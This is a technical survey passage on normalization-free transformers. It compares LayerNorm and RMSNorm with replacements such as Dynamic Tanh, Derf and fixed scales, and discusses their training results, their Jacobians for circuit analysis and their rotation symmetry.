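If one token has σ = 1 and another has σ = 10, both with a mean of zero, LayerNorm leaves a coordinate of 2 in the first token unchanged and reduces a coordinate of 50 in the second to 5. Only the large value shrinks, even though LayerNorm is linear within each token. Zhu and colleagues found that about 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of the curve. The extreme values come from a few coordinates, and in the image classifier some are above 50 or below −50.

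The curve looks like the function tanh, which is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. DyT therefore applies tanh to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors, as in LayerNorm, and α is a single learned number for each DyT layer. With α = 0.5, tanh(αx) maps an input of 0.2 to about 0.1, and inputs of 10 and 100 both to almost exactly 1. One DyT layer replaces each normalization layer, including the final one. DyT computes no statistics, so it has no per-token standard deviation σ.

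After training, each layer's α was roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its inputs. Unlike σ, α is the same for every token. For ordinary values, DyT therefore acts much like the fixed scale that Baroni and colleagues gave each layer of GPT-2. Unlike that scale, DyT also limits extreme values.

### Results from image models to LLaMA 70B

DyT worked in most image, speech and DNA models with the training settings that their developers had chosen for normalization. It raised the accuracy of a large vision transformer (ViT) from 83.1% to 83.6% on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. The largest image generator did slightly worse with DyT. DyT was a poor substitute for batch normalization in older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.9%.

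Language models needed two changes. For one, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings by a learned number that started at √d, which is 64 for a model of width 4,096. Without it, activations were too small at the start and training made little progress. RMSNorm would have scaled them up, but DyT's output is almost proportional to its input when the input is small.

They also had to tune the initial value of α, which hardly mattered in most other models. The best value was higher for the DyT layers before attention than for the others, and it fell as models got wider. It did not change with depth between 8 and 64 layers.

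With these changes, they trained LLaMA models on 200 billion tokens of The Pile:

| Model | Width | Initial α (attention / other) | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 0.6 / 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| LLaMA 34B | 8,192 | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| LLaMA 70B | 8,192 | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The average score on 15 benchmarks was also the same to three decimal places at every model size. DyT made the 7B model about 8% faster in both training and inference.

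This is the best evidence that DyT works in large language models, but the 70B model was trained on only 200 billion tokens. That is fewer than three per parameter, far below the 20 or so that are compute-optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws. Tuning α also took extra training runs of 30 billion tokens each. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also found that a 7B model with DyT matched one with RMSNorm, but it shares two authors with the original DyT paper, so it is not an independent replication.

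### Deriving tanh from RMSNorm

Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because of its shape. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, showed that it also follows from RMSNorm after two simplifications. Without the gain, the derivative of RMSNorm's output $y_i$ with respect to its input $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right),$$

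where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Set the derivative to zero whenever $i \neq j$. This removes the influence of each coordinate on the others.
2. Replace the length $\lVert x\rVert$, which varies from token to token, with a constant $1/\alpha$.
3. Solve the equation that remains for each coordinate,

$$\frac{dy_i}{dx_i} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\left(1-\frac{y_i^2}{d}\right), \qquad y_i(0)=0.$$

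The solution is $y_i = \sqrt{d}\,\tanh(\alpha x_i)$, which is DyT once γ absorbs the factor $\sqrt{d}$. That factor is also the largest output RMSNorm can produce in one coordinate, which happens when all the others are zero. (The first step leaves a diagonal Jacobian, which *SCALAR* (2025) used to make the derivatives of a whole MLP block affordable to compute.)

Stollenwerk also found a way to avoid working with derivatives. RMSNorm divides $x_i$ by a number that depends on $x_i^2$ and on the sum of the other squared coordinates. Replacing only that sum with a constant $B$ gives

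$$y_i = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{B + x_i^2}}.$$

He calls this function the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit (DyISRU). It is also S-shaped but levels off more slowly than tanh.

To compare the two, he took a random vector of 100 numbers, gradually increased its largest coordinate, and fitted both functions to RMSNorm's output for that coordinate. The average error was 0.33 for DyT and less than 0.01 for DyISRU, on a scale where the maximum output is 10. The test was almost certain to favor DyISRU, because its formula assumes that the other 99 coordinates stay fixed, as they did here. In a real model, they differ from token to token.

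Stollenwerk did not train any models, but a later search for better functions included DyISRU's curve under the name "isru". The curve imitates RMSNorm more closely than tanh does, but it reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for tanh, and produced worse images in two image generators.

### Derf and the search for a better curve

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran that search. They first changed S-shaped curves in a base-sized vision transformer to test which properties a function needs to replace normalization. With LayerNorm, this model reaches 82.3% on ImageNet.

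| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on zero | Shift the curve sideways or vertically | Accuracy falls with larger shifts; training fails at a shift of 2 |
| Bounded | Use functions that keep growing | Slow-growing ones reach 82.1–82.2%; a straight line fails |
| Sensitive near zero | Make the middle of the curve flat | Small flat regions do little harm; training fails when the region extends to ±3 |
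| Monotonic | Use waves or humps | Accuracy is 80.7–81.6% |

They then compared functions that have all four properties. The best was erf, another S-shaped curve, which is a rescaled version of the cumulative normal distribution. Their replacement layer, Dynamic erf (Derf), also has a learned shift $s$:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x) = \gamma\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)+\beta.$$

Derf reached 82.8% on the same benchmark and beat both LayerNorm and DyT in the larger image models, speech models and DNA models. On language, it only matched LayerNorm. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on OpenWebText had a validation loss of 2.94 with either LayerNorm or Derf and 2.97 with DyT.

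In all ten models tested, training loss was lowest with normalization, higher with Derf and highest with DyT. Derf's advantage must therefore come from generalizing better to new data. This may explain the difference between domains, because better generalization helps an image classifier that sees the same pictures hundreds of times but matters less for a language model that rarely sees the same text twice.

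### Smaller and shorter runs show larger gaps

Later tests of DyT in language models have been less favorable. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, trained Llama-style models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained for only 1,000 steps. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained for 5,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The losses below come from different datasets, so only the gaps are comparable.

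| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens processed | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | +0.01 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.877 | 2.894 | +0.017 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 3.216 | 3.299 | +0.083 |
| Abouzeid | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.883 | 4.201 | +0.318 |
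| Verma | 1.3 billion | 0.16 billion | 3.348 | 3.697 | +0.349 |
| Verma | 64 million | 0.16 billion | 3.631 | 4.313 | +0.682 |

The gap is largest in the shortest runs, which suggests that DyT models learn more slowly at first and later catch up. Extending training from 5,000 to 10,000 steps cut the gap for Verma's 64-million-parameter model from 0.68 to 0.36. Zhu and colleagues trained for longer, about 50,000 steps.

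Tuning probably explains part of the rest. Abouzeid started α at 0.5 for attention and 0.3 elsewhere, while Zhu and colleagues had found that 1.0 and 0.5 worked best at that width. Byun and colleagues chose their settings on the 1-billion-parameter model and reused them for the smaller one, where DyT did worse. But tuning can't explain everything, because Verma tried four initial values of α on the 64-million-parameter model and the best still left a gap of 0.57.

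DyT beat LayerNorm in one of Verma's settings, with a validation loss 27% lower. The 64-million-parameter models in that setting were trained on only 1 million tokens of text, repeated about 160 times. The LayerNorm model memorized the text, and its validation loss reached 9.4, not far below the 10.8 of random guessing. Stopping training earlier would probably have avoided much of this overfitting.

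Verma argues that DyT acts as a regularizer because limiting activations restricts what the model can memorize, and that this restriction hurts when data is plentiful. The second claim is doubtful, because starting with a larger α reduced DyT's disadvantage on the larger dataset. For a given input, a larger α pushes tanh further into its flat range, so if limiting activations too much were the problem, a larger α should have made it worse.

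Two of Verma's six small Llama-style models with DyT failed to train, and their loss never fell below about 7.4. The failures seem to involve SwiGLU, the MLP design in Llama models, which multiplies two projections of the input together. All three runs with a different gating function trained normally. But SwiGLU doesn't always prevent DyT models from training, since the LLaMA models that Zhu and colleagues trained also use it.

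Abouzeid found a less visible failure in Derf. With the standard AdamW optimizer, Derf and DyT had almost the same loss. With Muon, a newer optimizer, RMSNorm's loss fell to 3.32 and DyT's to 3.54, but Derf's rose to 4.29. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast, and by the end of training 83% of the values in a late Derf layer were in the flat part of the curve, compared with 10% under AdamW. The run never crashed, so a researcher without a baseline might not have noticed the problem. Lowering the initial α from 0.5 to 0.3 closed about 80% of the gap.

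### Why depth and initialization matter more

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) offers a theory of why these models are harder to tune. The theory describes how much gradients grow as they travel backward through a transformer with random initial weights.

In both kinds of model, every layer adds to the residual stream, so the average squared size of its coordinates, $q$, grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Each MLP layer then amplifies the squared gradient by a factor of 1 plus a term that depends on how strongly the layer's input responds to changes in the stream:

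- LayerNorm divides every coordinate by σ, which is about $\sqrt{q}$. The squared response is $1/q$, so the extra term at block $b$ is proportional to $1/b$.
- With tanh or erf, only coordinates near zero respond, because the curve is flat elsewhere. Their share shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{q}$, so the extra term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{b}$, which falls more slowly.

Multiplying these factors from block $b$ to the last block $B$ gives a total amplification of roughly

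$$\left(\frac{B}{b}\right)^{\zeta} \text{ with LayerNorm}, \qquad e^{(\sqrt{B}-\sqrt{b})/\sqrt{\lambda}} \text{ with DyT or Derf}.$$

The exponent ζ is at most 1, while λ depends on the initial weights and can be arbitrarily small. Making a deep network four times as deep multiplies its total amplification by at most about 4 with LayerNorm, but roughly squares it with DyT or Derf, so a factor of 50 becomes about 2,500.

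A smaller α slows this growth, but deeper models need ever smaller values to match LayerNorm. Alekseev tested the prediction by training vision transformers with Derf on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. Derf models stopped learning beyond a certain depth, and a smaller α raised that limit. Larger initial weights made them fail sooner. The LayerNorm models trained normally across the whole range. Setting α as low as 0.1 made learning very slow. These were short, single runs, so they support the general trend but not exact limits.

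In the LLaMA experiments, the best initial α depended on width and not on depth, which doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. The theory concerns stability, while Zhu and colleagues looked for the lowest loss among a few values of α, and all their depths may have been within the stable range. Width could matter because of how developers set the initial weights. If the weights have the same spread at every width, as in Alekseev's vision models, each layer of a wider model produces larger outputs, which calls for a smaller α.

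### Newer replacements often bring back a per-token scale

Several newer methods keep some of DyT's design but let the scale depend on the token again. Byun and colleagues propose Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh (BHyT), which divides by the token's σ before applying tanh:

$$\mathrm{BHyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh\left(\frac{k\,x}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $k$ is a fixed number. With the paper's example value of 0.1, the curve doesn't bend much until a coordinate reaches ten times σ, so BHyT is close to ordinary RMSNorm for most inputs. To save time, BHyT measures σ once per block and estimates it for the MLP layer. Its loss was lower than RMSNorm's at both model sizes, 2.802 against 2.877 for the larger one.

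*SeeDNorm* (2025) keeps RMSNorm but makes its gain depend on the input, partly because DyT's gradients vanish at extreme values. *Holonorm* (Noupa Yongueng and Tembine, 2025) replaces tanh with a function that shrinks the whole vector without changing its direction.

The most radical proposal comes from Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*. LENS replaces each LayerNorm with a tiny MLP that reads the token's whole vector and outputs two numbers, a scale $a$ and a shift $b$:

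$$\mathrm{LENSNorm}(x)_i = a(x)\,x_i + b(x).$$

Other small MLPs replace the softmax in attention. The purpose is to run almost everything as matrix multiplication, so that chips need less specialized circuitry. In language models with 14 to 70 million parameters, replacing both parts and retraining brought next-token accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points of that of the original models.

None of these methods helps much with the problems that led interpretability researchers to remove LayerNorm. In BHyT, SeeDNorm and LENS, the scale still depends on the whole token, so components still affect each other through it. LENS also replaces a simple formula for σ with a small neural network that researchers would have to interpret.

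### Is squashing necessary?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that normalization seems indispensable because it squashes extreme values, which no fixed linear map can do. But Heimersheim, as well as Baroni and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use fixed linear maps instead of normalization, with only a small increase in loss. The two findings are compatible because training a model from random weights has different requirements from fine-tuning one that is already trained.

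Models trained from scratch usually need something to limit how large their activations grow. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh from DyT and left only the learned scale, two vision transformers reached about 60% accuracy and then diverged. Chen and colleagues also found that a linear function failed, but it reached about 82% when they clipped it at a maximum value, even one as high as 5, so the function doesn't need to be S-shaped. It doesn't need a maximum either, because a mixture of 90% tanh and 10% linear function also trained well, although it grows without bound. A half-and-half mixture failed. Training seems to depend on large inputs not producing outputs that are too large.

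A model can also learn from scratch without squashing if something else keeps its activations under control. Zhu and colleagues also tested σReparam, a method that limits how strongly each weight matrix can stretch its input. It reached 82.5% on ImageNet with no normalization layers and no squashing function in their place, slightly above LayerNorm's 82.3%.

A trained model has already passed through the unstable early phase, but its weights depend on the normalization it was trained with. GPT-2 breaks if every σ (the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by) is made constant at once. During fine-tuning, however, it learns to produce shorter first-token vectors, which leaves fewer extreme values for tanh to squash, and σ is fairly steady for most other tokens. The S-shaped curves that inspired DyT came from image and speech models.

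TaperNorm, the gradual method of Kanavalau and colleagues, connects the two cases, since small models that started from random weights with normalization learned to do without it later in training. The LENS results are similar but less clear. An image classifier with LENS reached 71.9% accuracy after 50 epochs (passes through the data) when it started from trained weights, but only 51.7% when it started from scratch. However, the first model also benefited from its earlier training. In smaller image models that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch for 400 epochs, LENS roughly matched or beat the standard design. Starting from trained weights may therefore save time without being necessary for success.

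GPT-2 can be fine-tuned to work without squashing, but nobody has shown this for a large modern model with stronger outliers. Models with DyT have been trained from scratch at up to 70 billion parameters, but they keep a nonlinear function everywhere the fine-tuned GPT-2 has a linear map.

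## What do linear and elementwise replacements make possible in circuit analysis?

To trace a circuit, researchers need to know how much one part of a model changes when an earlier part changes. For small changes, a layer's Jacobian matrix measures this. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. A Jacobian with fewer large entries leaves researchers with fewer connections to explain.

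### Three Jacobians

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives the full Jacobian of LayerNorm. Leaving out the small constant ε and writing $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ for the normalized vector, it is

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}} = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T - \frac{1}{d}zz^T\right).$$

The first subtraction cancels any change along the all-ones vector, and the second cancels any change that only lengthens the centered vector. The matrix is dense because $zz^T$ has an entry for every pair of coordinates, and it differs between tokens because $z$ and σ do. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the matrix can stretch a small change by at most a factor of the largest gain divided by σ, so small changes to tokens with long vectors have only a weak effect on the output.

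Dynamic Tanh (DyT) treats each coordinate separately, so its Jacobian has entries only on the diagonal:

$$J_{\mathrm{DyT}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\gamma_i\,\alpha\,(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i))\big).$$

These entries still depend on the token. A fixed scale $\bar\sigma$ gives the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)P/\bar\sigma$, which is the same for every token. Here $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so in a model that uses it the matrix is also diagonal.

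The table shows the difference for the two-dimensional residual stream (3, 4) from the first section. All gains are 1, α is 0.5 and the fixed scale is 3.54. Each pair of brackets encloses one row of the Jacobian.

| Layer | Jacobian at (3, 4) | Jacobian at (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | [0.181, −0.136], [−0.136, 0.102] | [0.091, −0.068], [−0.068, 0.051] |
| DyT | [0.090, 0], [0, 0.035] | [0.005, 0], [0, 0.001] |
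| Fixed scale | [0.283, 0], [0, 0.283] | [0.283, 0], [0, 0.283] |

The value −0.136 measures how one coordinate influences the other through σ. DyT and the fixed scale both remove this influence, but only the fixed scale has the same Jacobian at both points.

*SCALAR* estimates how much memory these Jacobians would take for GPT-2 Small, with 1,024 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers:

| Type of function | Numbers to store | Memory |
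|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain and bias | 768 in total | 4 kB |
| Fixed weight matrix | 768 × 768 in total | 4 MB |
| DyT | 768 per token | 3 MB |
| LayerNorm | 768 × 768 per token | 768 MB |
| Self-attention | 768 × 768 per pair of tokens | 2.25 TB |

The LayerNorm figure is too low. At four bytes per number, as in the DyT figure, 1,024 matrices of that size take about 2.4 GB.

But there is no need to store those matrices, because $z$, σ and the fixed gains determine them completely. To multiply the Jacobian by a vector $v$, a program can compute

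$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}\,v = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot\left(v - \bar v\,\mathbf{1} - \frac{z\cdot v}{d}\,z\right),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of $v$'s coordinates. This takes 769 stored numbers per token, or about 3 MB for the whole sequence, the same as DyT. The memory argument for DyT is therefore weaker than the table suggests, although DyT does make the algebra simpler.

A constant Jacobian also lets researchers calculate how strongly one component's output weights feed into a later layer's input weights without running the model on any text. With LayerNorm, the strength of each connection also depends on σ. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), which tries to explain early processing in GPT-2 from its weights, found that σ in effect acts as an if-then condition on token positions. A model with a fixed scale has to implement such a condition another way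 or do without it.

### Jacobian SAEs and the SCALAR experiment

Even if researchers train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, each output feature may still depend slightly on thousands of input features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train the two SAEs together and penalize the connections between them:

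$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction errors} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, and $k$ is the number of features each SAE keeps active per token.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. But only the active features matter for a given token, so with $k = 32$ active on each side, there are 1,024 entries per token to compute. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

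A derivative describes only small changes, so a feature with a slope near zero could still have a large effect when it switches off. One test of this in Pythia-410M lowered active input features by 1 (a typical value is 2.5). For 97.7% of feature pairs, the resulting change was almost exactly the size the Jacobian predicted.

Their method covers only the MLP layer itself, which starts after normalization. *SCALAR*, whose authors include Heimersheim, extends the derivation to a whole MLP block, $x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, which runs from one point in the residual stream to the next. The test model was a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters and vectors of 64 numbers, trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. The researchers replaced its LayerNorm layers with DyT by fine-tuning. The Jacobian between active features is then

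$$J = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\big(I + W_2\,D_\phi\,W_1\,D_h\big)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

From right to left, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ converts the active input features into a residual stream vector, the matrix in brackets transforms that vector, and $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ converts the result into output features. Inside the brackets, $I$ is the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the MLP unchanged. The other term multiplies the vector by the slopes of DyT ($D_h$), then the MLP's input weights ($W_1$), the slopes of its activation function ($D_\phi$) and its output weights ($W_2$). Both $D$ matrices are diagonal, so multiplying by them only rescales rows or columns.

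In a model without LayerNorm, $D_h$ would be a constant matrix that researchers could fold into $W_1$, so only the activation function's slopes would vary between tokens. With LayerNorm, $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ replaces $D_h$, and the shortcut above keeps the product practical to compute.

The SCALAR benchmark measures how many connections between two SAEs a model needs. Each SAE has 512 features, so there are 262,144 possible connections. The benchmark ranks them by importance, deletes all but the top $n$, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Repeating this for many values of $n$ gives a curve, and the score is the area under it. A lower score means fewer connections are enough.

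| MLP layer | Ordinary SAEs | Jacobian SAEs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | 14.1% worse |
| Total | 348,477 | 344,760 | 1.1% better |

The published total improvement of 8.54% seems to come from a unit error. The paper gives the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000, and adding the printed numbers without converting them produces exactly 8.54%. In common units, the total falls by about 3,700 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty for layer 2 alone (6,000). The Jacobian SAEs also had an advantage because the researchers tried 12 penalty strengths for each layer and kept the one with the best score.

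The penalty makes connections sparser in some layers but makes the SAEs less accurate. A second version of the score leaves out most of the reconstruction error by comparing predictions with those of the model running on complete SAE reconstructions. On this version, the strongest penalty improved layer 2's score by 91%, but layer 3's score got worse at every penalty strength.

It is also unclear how much DyT contributed to these results. The derivation covers the whole block with its skip connection, but the paper labels the Jacobian SAE results as being for the "feedforward layer" alone. If the first SAE was trained on the MLP's already normalized input, the DyT slopes were not part of the calculation. The researchers could not train the Jacobian SAEs effectively across a full transformer block, where attention also connects different tokens, and they did not try them on GPT-2 Small.

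### Features still interact inside the tanh

DyT's gain and bias fold into the next layer's weights, but its tanh does not. Baroni and colleagues object that DyT is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands. Freezing it is also more complicated than freezing LayerNorm's single σ per token, because DyT's ratio of output to input, $\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$, differs for each coordinate. A model as wide as GPT-2 Small would have 768 of these ratios per token.

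The final layer poses the same problem for direct logit attribution (DLA). With DyT as the final layer, as in the models of Zhu and colleagues, the logits are

$$z = \big(\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha r)+\beta\big)W_U.$$

With the ratios frozen, the components' contributions and the constant bias add up to the logit. But removing a component changes the ratios, just as it changes σ in a model with LayerNorm. DLA is therefore approximate again, whereas its error in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Small was zero.

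Suppose two features each write 1 to the same coordinate, nothing else writes to it, and α and γ are both 1. The output is $\tanh(1+1) = 0.964$, but $\tanh(1)+\tanh(1) = 1.523$. There are several ways to say how much each feature contributes:

| Measure | Each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the feature is alone | 0.762 | 1.523 |
| Frozen ratio (DLA) | 0.482 | 0.964 |
| Drop when the feature is removed (direct effect) | 0.202 | 0.405 |
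| Gradient × contribution | 0.071 | 0.141 |

With a fixed scale of 1, every entry in the middle column would be 1. With DyT, removing either feature has little effect because the other alone pushes the tanh most of the way to its limit. Ablating the features one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, even though removing them together would eliminate the entire output.

For small inputs, the interaction nearly disappears. If the features contribute $u$ and $v$ after multiplication by α, then

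$$\tanh(u+v) - \tanh(u) - \tanh(v) \approx -uv(u+v).$$

At $u = v = 0.1$, the combined output is only 1% below the sum of the separate outputs. In the LayerNorm models that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 99% of values fell in the nearly straight part of the curve. If DyT language models are similar, strong interactions should occur only in a few coordinates with extreme values.

In those coordinates, though, one feature can almost completely mask another's effect. A feature that adds 1 to a coordinate changes the output by 0.762 if the coordinate was at 0, but by only 0.004 if it was already at 3. DyT confines this interference to coordinates that both features write to, while LayerNorm spreads it to all of them through σ. But an SAE feature usually has some component along most residual stream coordinates, so many pairs of features will overlap.

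### From attribution to proof

A fixed linear map also makes it easier to prove statements about a circuit. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani turns explanations of circuits into statements that an SMT solver can check. The solver tries to prove that a statement holds for every permitted input or to find a counterexample.

Such solvers work best with addition, multiplication by constants and comparisons. LayerNorm's square root and division are awkward to encode exactly, and DyT's tanh contains exponentials, which ordinary exact arithmetic cannot represent. DyT's simple Jacobian is therefore little help here. A DyT variant also diverged in Somani's training runs at GPT-2 scale.

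His first solution was BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for normalization. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive values from the negative ones, and keeps the total size of each group within a set band. If a group's total is too large, BandNorm subtracts a threshold from its values and sets any that fall below zero to zero. If the total is too small, it raises the active values. The solver can treat the layer as a collection of linear maps, each valid for some range of inputs.

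The boundaries between these ranges made it harder to prove robustness, one of the properties Somani wanted to verify. A model is robust if its answer stays the same when every coordinate of the final residual stream shifts by up to some amount. With BandNorm, the verifier first has to show that no permitted shift crosses a boundary. In one retrained small model, it could not do this for 64 of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks, and returned "unknown". It found no shift that changed the answer, so the model may well have been robust. An earlier BandNorm model had passed all the robustness checks, which suggests that the problem depends on the training run. BandNorm also had a much higher loss than LayerNorm at GPT-2 scale.

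Removing normalization worked better. Somani started from a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention, and gave each LayerNorm its own fixed scale, from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output. The gradual switch to fixed scales ended at step 3,400 of 5,000. Loss rose by 0.0087, but the baseline appears to be the model before the 5,000 steps, not a control with the same extra training, so this figure may understate how much removal raises the loss.

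Folding the fixed scales into the weights produces a mathematically equivalent model, but it changes the order of operations, so the outputs can differ noticeably in low-precision arithmetic. Somani therefore folded the weights in 64-bit precision and compared the folded and unfolded models in 32-bit precision before exporting the exact values.

### An exact robustness radius

Without a final normalization layer, the logits are an affine function of the final residual stream. Suppose the model prefers token $a$ to token $b$ by a margin $m$, and their unembedding vectors after folding are $u_a$ and $u_b$. If every coordinate can shift by up to ε, the margin can fall by at most $\varepsilon\lVert u_a-u_b\rVert_1$, where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The largest shift that cannot reverse the preference is therefore

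$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_a-u_b\rVert_1}.$$

If $u_a-u_b = (2,-1,1)$ and the margin is 0.8, the radius is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Shifting the coordinates by −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 reduces the margin to zero, so the bound is exact. Verification requires no search or boundary checks.

This property does not always require removing the final normalization layer. The same formula would work with a final RMSNorm that has no bias, because dividing both logits by the same positive σ cannot change which is larger. GPT-2's LayerNorm has a bias that σ does not scale, so the point at which the answer flips also depends on σ. Earlier normalization layers are a separate obstacle because their square roots are generally irrational, which rules out exact calculation with fractions.

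### The verified quote circuit

The main demonstration at GPT-2 scale was a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani built and checked it in four steps:

1. Replace the learned attention pattern in the circuit with a symbolic program, which chooses tokens to attend to by simple rules about their identities and positions.
2. Train only the value and output weights of this new attention mechanism, with all other weights frozen.
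3. Compute the circuit's two candidate logits for each prompt in exact fractions. The MLP layers use LeakyReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines, so the sign of each input determines which line applies.
4. Check the circuit's answers, its dependence on each connection and its robustness.

The second step prevents the model from bypassing the program. In smaller models, ordinary training after installation sometimes made the program irrelevant, and attempts to prevent this could move the behavior to another head. With everything else frozen, the model with the program's output switched off is exactly the same before and after training, so training cannot have created a way to bypass the program.

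The resulting circuit has three connections. On all 1,280 prompts, it outputs the correct mark, gives the same answer after the specified irrelevant changes to the text, and stays correct under small shifts of the final residual stream. Removing any one connection changes the answer on at least one prompt. The check took 67 seconds.

Most of this consists of running 1,280 prompts in exact arithmetic. The robustness result is stronger because it covers infinitely many shifts around each prompt, but only at the final residual stream. The check on connections doesn't rule out a smaller circuit made of different connections.

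The proof also applies to a modified model. Somani inserted the program rather than finding it in GPT-2, and the model's own route still closes quotations correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. These prompts are a fixed set that includes those used during development, so the proof doesn't cover new ones. Before building this version, Somani had searched for a circuit that would also work on held-out prompts, but the quote circuit got one of them wrong and he stopped, as the protocol required.

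For a second task, choosing the right closing bracket, the search found a circuit with no errors, but it needed all 144 attention heads, so the search found no small circuit for this task even with every LayerNorm removed. There is no matching search in the same model with LayerNorm, so we can't tell from this experiment whether removing it made the circuits smaller.

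## Which replacements leave the residual stream without preferred axes?

The choice of replacement also determines whether the residual stream has a privileged basis. The definitions of RMSNorm, a fixed scale and Dynamic Tanh (DyT) show which changes of basis each one allows.

### RMSNorm commutes with every rotation

Write each token's vector $x$ as a row, so that multiplying it by a matrix $Q$ on the right gives its new coordinates. $Q$ is a rotation if $QQ^T = I$. (This definition includes reflections, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A rotation preserves length:

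$$\lVert xQ\rVert^2 = xQQ^Tx^T = xx^T = \lVert x\rVert^2.$$

RMSNorm without its gain is $N(x) = x/\sigma(x)$, and σ is just the vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. So $\sigma(xQ) = \sigma(x)$, and

$$N(xQ) = \frac{xQ}{\sigma(xQ)} = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,Q = N(x)\,Q.$$

Rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating afterwards, a property called rotation equivariance. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) proves that this also holds with the small constant ε in the denominator.

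The learned gain breaks rotational symmetry because it multiplies each coordinate by a different number. Suppose the normalized vector is (1.41, 0) and the gains are 1 and 3. Applying the gains and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), but rotating first gives (1, 3). Folding the gain into the next layer's weights solves this.

LayerNorm without its gain and bias commutes with rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes this symmetry. Folding the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream turns this LayerNorm into RMSNorm, which commutes with every rotation.

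Yukhimchuk and colleagues removed the obstacle differently, by giving RMSNorm a single gain shared by all coordinates. They wanted to let users send rotated vectors to a remote server, which would run a rotated model without receiving the originals. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models on biomedical text, the shared gain raised perplexity by only 0.4%, so these models hardly needed separate gains.

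### Rotating a whole model

Once the gains are in the weights, a researcher can rotate the entire residual stream without changing the model's function:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix by $Q$ on the right, so that the stream starts as $xQ$ instead of $x$. In GPT-2, do the same with the position embeddings.
2. Leave the normalization layers alone. They now output $N(x)Q$.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads the stream by $Q^T$ on the left. Since $N(x)Q\,Q^TW_{\mathrm{in}} = N(x)W_{\mathrm{in}}$, every attention head and MLP neuron gets the same input as before.
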